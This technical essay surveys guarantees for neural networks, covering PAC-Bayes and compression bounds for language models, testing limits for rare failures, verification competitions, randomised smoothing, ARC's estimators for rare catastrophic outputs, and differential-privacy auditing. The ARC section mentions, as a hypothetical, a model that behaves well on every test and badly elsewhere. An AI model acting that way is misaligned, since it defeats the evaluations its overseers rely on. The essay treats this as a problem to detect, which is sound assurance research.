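Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, published what were, to their knowledge, the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers a randomised network. Each time this network receives an image, it draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q centred near the trained values. The analyst also fixes a distribution P before seeing the data. The penalty is the divergence KL(Q‖P), which is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as Q moves away from P or becomes narrower. If a network still works after random changes to its weights, Q can be broad and the penalty small. With probability at least 1 − δ,

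kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1),

where kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far apart two error rates are.

Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 MNIST images. For one network with 471,000 parameters, the penalty was 5,144, equivalent to a description of about 7,400 bits, which makes the right-hand side of the bound about 0.094. The randomised network's training error was 2.8%, and the largest true error within a KL divergence of 0.094 from it is 16.1%. Adding a square root to the training error, as the finite-class formula does, would have given about 24.5%, because that formula is loose when errors are rare. Their six architectures had bounds between 16% and 22%. When they trained on random labels, the penalty rose to 201,131 and the bound to 135%.

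The bound distinguishes learning from memorising, which no measure of the class could do. But it applies to the randomised network, not the original one, and it is about five times the error rate of roughly 3% measured on held-out images.

### Bounds that move the wrong way

Even a bound that is too large could be informative if it rose and fell with the real error. By 2019 theorists had derived many bounds from the sizes of a network's trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how these bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on m examples from MNIST, for different values of m. The test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, so 16 times as much data cuts the error to less than a third and makes the bounds more than six times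 as large. The bounds grow because training on more examples moves the weights farther from their starting point. These networks were trained with an update after every image, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the trouble to the method of proof, uniform convergence. A uniform bound requires the true error to be close to the error on the data for every model that training might produce, on every typical dataset. They constructed a case in which this must fail, where each input has a few informative coordinates and a great many coordinates of pure noise. One step of gradient descent gives a classifier whose weights combine the true signal with the noise of the training examples. That stored noise hardly matters on a fresh input, so the true error is close to zero. Reversing the sign of all the noise coordinates in the training set gives an equally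 typical dataset, since the noise is symmetric, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. Any uniform bound has to allow for this pair of classifier and dataset, so it can't be much below 100%.

They found the same behaviour in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. Its error on random test points was small, but it misclassified every point in a dataset they made by moving each training point to the other sphere.

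The theorem covers only constructed cases, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that it doesn't rule out good bounds when training includes explicit regularisation. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few parameters and a good bound. They suggest that compression and randomisation may work on real networks in a similar way, by suppressing the part of the model that stores noise. That would explain why good bounds so often cover a modified network.

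Other researchers asked only whether a quantity taken from theory can rank networks by how well they generalise. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues computed more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), varying the training settings systematically. Some measures looked promising and others failed unexpectedly. Dziugaite and colleagues set a stricter test in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They required a measure to predict the direction of change in every experimental environment, since a good average can hide consistent failures. They ran 1.6 million comparisons on 24 measures, and every measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one environment. On one of the two image collections, some measures performed well in about 90% of environments. *Position* (2025) still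 calls many generalisation measures fragile.

The stricter standard suits a measure offered as an explanation of good generalisation, because a measure that captures the cause should not consistently rank networks in the wrong order. A developer who only wants a rough ranking can tolerate some reversals, but would need to know whether their networks resemble those in the environments where the measure fails.

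### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The original GPT-2 models choose among about 50,000 tokens, so uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits per token, and a bound above that is vacuous. Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss with a maximum, but this loss has none because a model can give the true token a probability close to zero. The usual way to cap the loss is to mix a little uniform guessing into every prediction.

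Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the independent examples. They trained GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, in a form with very few adjustable numbers, and proved a bound of 12.12 bits. On held-out text that model scored 10.53 bits, and much of its output was ungrammatical. Ordinary training of the same network produced a useful model that scored 4.35 bits, but its bound of 70.76 bits was too high to guarantee anything meaningful.

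*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of tokens as the sample size, which is far larger than the number of documents. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the proof only requires each token to be a fresh draw given the text before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound can stay low even when the model takes many more bits to describe. The team could therefore use published LLaMA 2 models, which still write well with each weight rounded to about two bits. The bounds were 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion parameters and 6.39 for the one with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing.

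These bounds cover the loss averaged over the contexts already in the dataset, with only the next token drawn anew. They don't cover the new contexts that every user supplies. They also rank models misleadingly. Larger models generally fit the data better, but the penalty grows with the square root of compressed size and is roughly three times as large at 70 billion parameters as at 7 billion, so someone who chose a model by its bound would pick the smaller one.

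*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. The paper applied it to the Pythia models, a public family of up to 12 billion parameters, at the point in training where each had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The largest term in the bound is C ln V, where V is the number of possible tokens and C is the size of the stored weights divided by the number of training tokens. In a typical example with three bits per weight, C is about 1/9. The bound on the gap is then about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token, while the training loss is around 2 nats and guessing would give a loss of about 11. The bound applies to a rounded and smoothed version of the model, and only on contexts from the data.

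If the ratio of parameters to tokens is fixed, the guaranteed gap gets smaller as models grow, because C stays constant while the variation in the loss and the damage from rounding both shrink. Finzi and colleagues also bounded the information in a model by adding up how far its loss fell during training. That total grew only with about the square root of the model's size, which suggests that C itself eventually falls. They acknowledge that this argument takes the shape of the training curve as given and doesn't explain it.

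Another way to get a bound is to count the features active inside a model instead of its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small this way, just below the 15.62 bits for guessing. When the calibration sample shrank from 200,000 to 32,000, the bound rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous.

Bounds improve when a developer keeps a pretrained model fixed and counts only what is added to it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a large add-on, then trained a very small one to imitate it and rounded the small one's parameters to five levels. For the model with the small add-on, their bounds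 guarantee an accuracy 9 to 51 points above the base model's and within 6 to 11 points of the measured accuracy. This model kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy achieved with the large add-on. The proof also requires that the base model not depend on the training questions, but pretraining may well have included some of them because they come from public collections.

A prompt is an even smaller addition, but it can still have too many possible forms for a useful bound when data are scarce. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000^20 possible forms. With 100 examples, the finite-class bound is 105 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses a more informative prior. If a language model fixed beforehand gives the tokens of the chosen prompt an average negative log-probability of 3 nats, the bound falls to 56 points, because likely prompts get a larger share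 of δ.

### What fresh data gives instead

Testing a finished model, such as the papaya classifier, is a case of the finite-class formula with |H| = 1, so ln|H| is zero. With 10,000 fresh examples and 95% confidence, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most √(ln 20 / 20,000), or 1.2 percentage points. This holds for a network of any size, without compressing or randomising it. Zhu and colleagues likewise observe that the compression penalty disappears for labelled data from a new source if the choice of model didn't depend on those data.

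Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, provide figures for comparing bounds with a test. To bound the error of a network without modifying it, they trained a second, simpler network with a good bound of its own and measured how often the two disagree on unlabelled images. Whenever the original is wrong, either the simpler one is wrong too or the two disagree, so the original's error rate is at most the simpler one's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. The table gives upper limits on the error of the unmodified networks at 99% confidence. The last row applies the exact binomial limit to the average test errors they measured on the standard 10,000 test images, which were 0.50% and 5.84%.

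| How the limit is obtained | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| From the sizes of the weights | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| From a partition of the inputs | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Simpler network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Simpler network with a compression bound | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Simpler network trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Plain test on 10,000 labelled images | 0.7% | 6.4% |

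The best bound by Bazinet and colleagues is itself largely a test, because when the simpler network learns from a random subset of the labelled images, the remaining ones serve as fresh test data for it. One practical advantage of the method is that the images used to measure disagreement need no labels.

The usual complaint about testing, that it takes data away from training, is rarely a good reason to prefer a training-set bound if the aim is a better guaranteed number. If a developer holds out half the data, the formula for the full training set gives a smaller allowance than the test only if |H| is at most 1/δ, which at 95% confidence means a choice among no more than 20 models. Testing several models on the same data also adds little to the allowance. If the developer fixes 1,000 models beforehand and tests them all on 10,000 examples, the allowance rises only from 1.2 to 2.2 points.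 This calculation fails if the developer keeps adjusting a model in response to its test score, because |H| must then include every model they might have reached.

A training-set bound can add an explanation that a test score lacks. A good test score shows that a network generalises but not why, whereas a bound links a small generalisation gap to a property such as a short description. If that property is the cause, it should separate learning from memorising, improve with more data and rank networks correctly. Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes penalty did separate learning from memorising. The weight-based bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter examined did not improve with more data, and none of the 24 measures in the 2020 study consistently ranked networks correctly. Compression is the most credible explanation so far, but nobody has shown in general why training finds networks that compress well.

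Guidance would also be valuable before training, when there is no model to test. Most of the bounds above can't provide it because they need the trained weights. The finite-class formula can be used in advance but is a poor guide. For the million-parameter network, it requires 1.1 billion examples to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, although in practice networks of that size generalise well on MNIST with 60,000. The leading term in the bound by Finzi and colleagues is more useful, since it depends only on the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the precision of the weights. The average-case theories that Simon and colleagues favour, which predict typical learning curves, are better suited to planning.

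### How rare a failure a test can rule out

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool when failures must be very rare, and a direct calculation works better. If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If it passes all n, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that makes this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a cutoff of p ≈ ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million tests if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

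A system that only just meets the target is also unlikely to pass. If its failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, a system needs a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the target.

Designers of airliners aim for about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for the most critical functions. By the same calculation, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could establish such rates. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year by Bayesian reasoning, in *Validation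 of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give only even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failures.

Having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote does not reduce the testing needed to establish reliability. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours will rarely fail together if their failures are independent, but programmers tend to find the same cases difficult. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at these rates would take as much testing as measuring the program's reliability directly.

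Tests of a language model are much cheaper than flight hours, and a company can run three million prompts, but judging the answers is difficult. If an automatic checker misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n prompts with no detected failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Even a proven rate of one in a million may not be low enough, because a service that answers a billion requests a day would still fail on about 1,000 of them.

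The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the requests the system will meet in use. Suppose a developer runs three million tests without a failure, but one request in a thousand is of a kind the tests never included. The system might fail on all of those, so the limit on its overall failure rate is about one in a thousand, not the one in a million that the tests seemed to show. Updating the model causes a similar problem, since the old tests were run on a different system. Training-set bounds don't avoid this either. Zhu and colleagues say theirs fail when the domain changes unless labelled data from the new domain are available.

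The calculation no longer holds when an adversary chooses the inputs, even if ordinary use stays the same. With a failure rate of one in a million, someone who sends a million random requests has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, and can then repeat it at will. A deliberate search is usually much faster. High average accuracy is little protection against such a search. Nagarajan and Kolter's network was accurate on random points but wrong on every point of a dataset chosen against it, even though each of those points was ordinary for its task. Against an adversary, the developer needs a guarantee for every input in a stated set, which a certificate for a single network can sometimes provide.

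## Choosing between a proof, a statistical certificate and an estimate for one trained network

Someone who has a network's weights can make three kinds of claim about it. A proof covers every input in a stated set. A statistical certificate also covers a set of inputs, but it relies on random samples, so it has a small chance of being false. An estimate is a number calculated from the weights, such as a failure rate, with no proven limit on its error.

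A network with two hidden neurons can illustrate how a proof, a statistical certificate and an estimate each work. The network takes one number, x, and its neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output, y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25, is correct when it is positive. The usual input is x = 0, but a disturbance can move it anywhere between −1 and 1. The property to prove is that y is positive for every x in that range.

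### Bound propagation

Testing a thousand values of x leaves the values between them unchecked. A verifier instead passes the whole range through the network at once.

The simplest method computes an interval for each quantity. If x lies between −1 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1. The lowest y these intervals allow is 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75, which is too low to prove the property. This bound is valid but loose, because it combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1, and no single x produces both.

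Linear bounds do better because they preserve how each neuron depends on x. On this range, h₂ is at most (x + 1)/2, the line joining its values at the two ends, and h₁ is at least x/2. So y is at least x/2 − (x + 1)/2 + 0.25 = −0.25. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line for h₁, but slopes of 0 and 1 both give a bound of −0.75 again, so verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

The verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting the range into cases, a technique called branch and bound. For x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0 and y is 0.25. For x between 0 and 1, h₁ equals x and h₂ is at most x, so y is at least 0.25, which completes the proof. But each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 50 neurons whose signs are undecided could need 2^50 cases, or about 10^15.

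### What current verifiers can prove

Verification researchers hold an annual competition in which a tool has to prove that a network has a given property, or find an input that violates it, within a time limit. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it solved 94% of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. This figure overstates the tool's ability, because almost a third of the tasks concern networks with only about 4,000 parameters.

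| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. Some of the VGG-16 tasks allow only one pixel to change, while the transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines. The people who proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks also removed the easy tasks.

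Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. One CIFAR-10 network trained for provable robustness classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% stay correct when every colour value may change by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 levels, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. The unmodified CIFAR-10 networks that Bazinet and colleagues tested classified about 94% of images correctly.

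A proof is also only as useful as its specification. The sentence filters have to recognise, for example, that a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The developers turned each sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space and took the smallest box containing them. The property to be proved is that the filter gives the same answer everywhere in the box. This was false for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, and some of the violations may be at points that correspond to no sentence. The property was proved for the other 418 boxes, but those proofs do not cover paraphrases that land outside the boxes.

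The verdict "proved" comes from a large program that may have bugs. The organisers counted one of α,β-CROWN's answers as wrong, in a set of tasks designed to hide violations, and 94 answers from another leading tool, NeuralSAT. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. This is weak evidence that ACT is better, because the proposers had removed the tasks with known violations, so a false "proved" would probably go unnoticed. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers on other tasks as wrong. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had no answers counted as wrong.

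Some "proved" verdicts in the competition are not meant as proofs. Two tools can fall back on conformal prediction for large networks, and a third, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when its search of sampled outputs finds no violation. A buyer should therefore ask which method produced a verdict. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematics. Audits should also check for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which can invalidate a certificate.

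### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Most verification tasks concern the neighbourhood of one input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) aimed to prove a network's accuracy over all its inputs. The researchers trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million possible inputs, and running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but with ten numbers there would be about 10^18 inputs.

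A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. These transformers pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can therefore group inputs that share a few features, such as their largest number, and bound the worst case in each group. Three features with 64 possible values each give only about 262,000 groups. The resulting bound is looser, because the proof treats every input in a group as if it were as bad as the worst one.

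Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but more faithful explanations of the network's mechanism gave tighter ones. A proof's length and the tightness of its bound are a useful test of an explanation, because a wrong explanation can't produce a short proof with a good bound.

The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. It looks like noise, and its effects mostly cancel in practice. A sum of 1,000 small errors with random signs is typically about 32 times the size of one error, but a proof has to allow for a sum 1,000 times that size. This overestimate compounds when several such matrices are multiplied together.

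Later work has extended the method to slightly richer networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained a layer of ReLU neurons as approximating an integral, which let them bound the layer's output without trying every input. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Its proofs ran about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These are real proofs, but the threefold speedup was on a toy problem, and the method is still far from handling a language model.

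*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends its method to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, by replacing part of the proof with an approximation. It approximates how the output changes very close to an input and multiplies the calculated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, a search by random sampling and deliberate attack still found false certificates. With a factor of 2, the search found none in the 450 cases tested, but the share of cases certified at a radius of 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. Because the factor of 2 is justified by those tests, the result is closer to a well-tested estimate than to a proof.

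### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the inside of the network altogether. Their method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the top class has a probability of at least p_A under this noise and every other class has at most p_B, then no change to the input smaller than

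R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. In practice p_B is usually set to 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the proof, the worst network that could have produced the observed probability has a flat boundary between the two answers. If the input moves a distance r straight towards that boundary, the probability of the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For any other network with the same observed probability, the top class stays ahead for at least that distance.

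The two-neuron network has such a boundary, since its answer is right for every x below 1.25 and wrong above it. With σ = 0.5 and the input at 0, the answer stays right under the noise with probability Φ(2.5), or 99.4%. The radius is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, the true distance to the boundary. A developer working from samples would know only a lower bound on the probability. If that bound is 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

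A lower bound of 0.99 at 99.9% confidence takes 688 noisy copies if the network gives the same answer on all of them. Larger radii soon require many more copies. If the network gives the same answer on 100,000 copies, the radius is 1.9, and if it does so on ten million, the radius is only 2.4.

A radius of 1.16 also allows only a small change when spread across a whole image. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, every value in a CIFAR-10 image can change at once by about 5 levels out of 255. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the change is less than one level.

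The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, and not the original network. An attacker may still be able to fool the original with a much smaller change. A developer who wants the protection must therefore deploy the vote, which requires running the network many times for each input. The certificate also guarantees only that the vote will not change within the certified radius, so a confidently wrong answer can have a large radius. The confidence level applies to each image separately, so as many as ten false certificates would be unsurprising among 10,000 images tested at 99.9%.

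In return, the method works on a network of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues certified an ImageNet classifier as correct on 49% of test images for every change smaller than 0.5. To do this, they had to train the network on noisy images. More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the images harder to recognise, so accuracy falls.

### From one network to the system around it

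An engineer can't work out how often a car's camera will miss a pedestrian from a certified radius around one photograph. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods cannot deliver the provable guarantees that such systems need. Two of their reasons are that verification doesn't scale to the networks people use and that analysis before deployment can't anticipate an open, changing environment. The scaling argument has weakened. They wrote that methods based on approximate bounds could handle about 10,000 hidden neurons, but the 2026 competition included a network with 138 million parameters. Their point about the environment still holds, because an engineer who can verify a larger network still doesn't know which inputs it will receive on the road.

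One proposed method has two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, often in simulation, to see how errors in each component affect the system's safety. They then analyse the learned component and try to bound its error rate with an ε and a δ, as in the papaya guarantee.

If the camera tends to fail when other sensors do, such as in fog, an average error rate is not enough and the analysis needs a limit on the error for each input.

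Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a network could meet such a standard alone, so they pair it with a runtime monitor. The monitor sorts recorded inputs into clusters, encloses each cluster in a box, and marks the box as good or bad according to whether the network was right on those inputs. It accepts the network's answer when a new input falls in a good box and rejects it when the input falls in a bad one. Two separate calculations then bound the error rate inside each box and how often future inputs fall into boxes marked good or bad.

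This requires a large but manageable amount of data. By the 3/n rule, if a box makes no errors on 300 fresh inputs, its error rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. For 100 such limits to all hold at once with 95% confidence, each box needs about 760 inputs, or 76,000 in total.

Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two calculations to future work, so their proposal is still only a plan for a guarantee. It also assumes i.i.d. inputs, and someone would have to keep checking that assumption in the changing environment that motivates the proposal.

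### Estimates that new explanations can revise

Proofs give loose bounds because they must assume that errors combine in the worst possible way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, proposes to drop this assumption. Christiano, Neyman and Xu described the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). Their estimator treats quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think they are related, then revises its answer.

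The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how an estimate can require far fewer runs than direct sampling. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Direct sampling would need around 10^18 runs to measure it, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. However, this estimate relies on independence. If the same inputs trigger all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

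For neural networks, ARC uses a method called cumulant propagation. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out the distribution of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input. In the earlier two-neuron network, x is now drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of ReLU(z) is μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s), where φ is the height of the normal curve. This gives 0.399 for h₁ and 0.396 for h₂, so the average y is 0.253. This answer is exact because there is only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the values that reach the next layer are no longer normally distributed. The method then tracks means, variances, covariances and some higher-order corrections (together known as cumulants), and its error comes from the terms it drops.

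ARC judges such estimators by a standard it calls the matching sampling principle. In the time it takes to run a network N times, the estimator should achieve an average squared error no greater than that of sampling, which is the variance of the output divided by N. The estimator may receive an explanation of the network about as long as the network itself, and this explanation doesn't have to be understandable to humans. To stop the explanation from containing the answer, the test averages over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

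The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC does not define formally. Roughly, it may not extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2^n possible inputs, and there is no other evidence that its average output is above zero. Sampling would estimate the average at 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would estimate it at 100/2^n unless given an explanation for the pattern. This requirement is meant to protect against a model that behaves well on every test and badly elsewhere. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a conjecture.

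In 2025 ARC reported that it had matched sampling on several problems with random structure, such as estimating what fraction of directions satisfy a set of random linear conditions. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) then gave methods that beat sampling on simple layered networks with random weights. For a layer width of n and an error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the best of these methods takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it did better than sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

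The results on rare events matter more for safety. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its method sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30% of the true value, using roughly as much computation as N samples would need. An event that rare has only about a 1% chance of appearing in N samples.

The theorem covers only polynomial activation functions, although the experiments used ReLU. It is also average-case over random weights and asymptotic in the width, so it guarantees nothing for a particular network or width. The method often took longer to run than sampling. Most importantly, it works on untrained networks, whereas an estimator for a trained network would have to account for the structure that training creates.

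Critics can fairly object that an estimate without an error bound is no guarantee, even if the method does well on average. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), concedes that such an estimator "could have terrible performance". It argues that any failure must have a structural cause, so there is some better argument that would correct the estimate if the estimator were given it. ARC plans to collect these arguments by watching the network as it trains. It also aims to guarantee that estimates are accurate on average over the randomness in training, even if nobody can verify the explanation behind an estimate.

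This reply gives good reason for research but does not yet answer the objection, because it rests on a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, a better argument does not help someone who does not have it, and without it they cannot tell a bad estimate from a good one. The Alignment Research Center researcher also acknowledges that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial case of structure in a trained model. Comparing estimates with sampling can build a track record for common events, but sampling is too weak to check estimates for the rare events that matter most.

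### Which kind suits which decision

A proof is the best choice for a small network whose required property can be stated exactly, such as an aircraft controller that must never advise a turn towards a nearby plane. Verifiers settle most such tasks within minutes, and the result holds even if an adversary chooses the input. Running two independent verifiers is worthwhile because a bug in one is more likely than a mistake in the underlying mathematics.

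Smoothing suits an image classifier that is too large to verify and whose inputs an attacker may change slightly. The operator has to accept lower accuracy and run the classifier many times per image. Smoothing works poorly for text because replacing one word can reverse the meaning, and adding a little noise to every word makes no sense.

Neither method measures how often a system will fail in ordinary use, because both describe only the surroundings of particular inputs. A test on fresh data estimates that rate, provided that future inputs resemble the test data. A monitor like the one Bensalem and colleagues propose could then reduce the remaining failures.

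None of these methods is yet adequate for very rare and very harmful behaviour in a large language model. Nobody can write "catastrophic" as a formal property, and ARC's estimators do not yet work on trained large language models. If they eventually do, developers could reasonably use them to decide which inputs to investigate or which of two training runs looks more worrying, since a mistake there would mainly waste time. But it would be reckless to release a model because an estimate puts the chance of catastrophe at 10^−18, when one unnoticed correlation could make the true chance one in a million.

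## Auditing the running system for violations of its guarantee

A theorem describes a mathematical object, and the running system may not match it. The code may contain a mistake, the computer rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact, and the hardware, the users or other software may behave in ways the proof excludes. An audit can reveal problems that rereading the proof can't, because the auditor runs the real system and looks for violations of its guarantee. Differential privacy suits audits especially well because it limits how often any attack can succeed, so an auditor can carry out an attack, measure its success rate and compare that with the limit.

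### The definition of differential privacy

An old survey technique is a simple case. Each respondent to an embarrassing yes-or-no question answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is weak evidence about the respondent, because people whose true answer is "no" also say "yes" a quarter of the time. Changing a respondent's true answer would change the probability of a "yes" by a factor of three. The researcher can still estimate the overall share of true "yes" answers, because the rate of false answers is known.

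Differential privacy extends this to any algorithm with a random element. Such an algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D′) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D) is in S) + δ.

In the survey, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit. When M is a training algorithm, its output is the trained model. The guarantee is worst-case, so it holds for every dataset, every person in it and every attacker, whatever the attacker already knows. It can still be too weak to matter, because at ε = 8, one person's data may make an outcome about 3,000 times more likely.

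Developers usually train private models with DP-SGD. At each step, the algorithm shrinks each example's gradient to a length of at most C, adds up the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C. One example can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a shift of that size. The privacy loss, measured by ε, accumulates over the steps. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) notes that adding up the ε of each step gives a vacuous total, far above 10,000, for an accurate network. Sharper proofs give totals below 10 for the same algorithm.

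### From an attack to a lower limit on ε

To audit a training algorithm, the auditor takes a dataset D, adds one example to make D′ and trains many models on each. The auditor then runs a membership inference attack on each model to guess whether it was trained on the extra example. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained on D′ for which the guess is "yes", and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the same share for models trained on D.

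The audit inequality follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of models for which the attack guesses "member". The probability that M(D′) is in S is then the TPR, and the probability that M(D) is in S is the FPR. So TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%, and δ is 0.00001. Then ε is at least ln 19.999, or about 3. If the developer had claimed an ε of 1, the claim would look false, because an ε of 1 limits the TPR to about 2.7% at that FPR.

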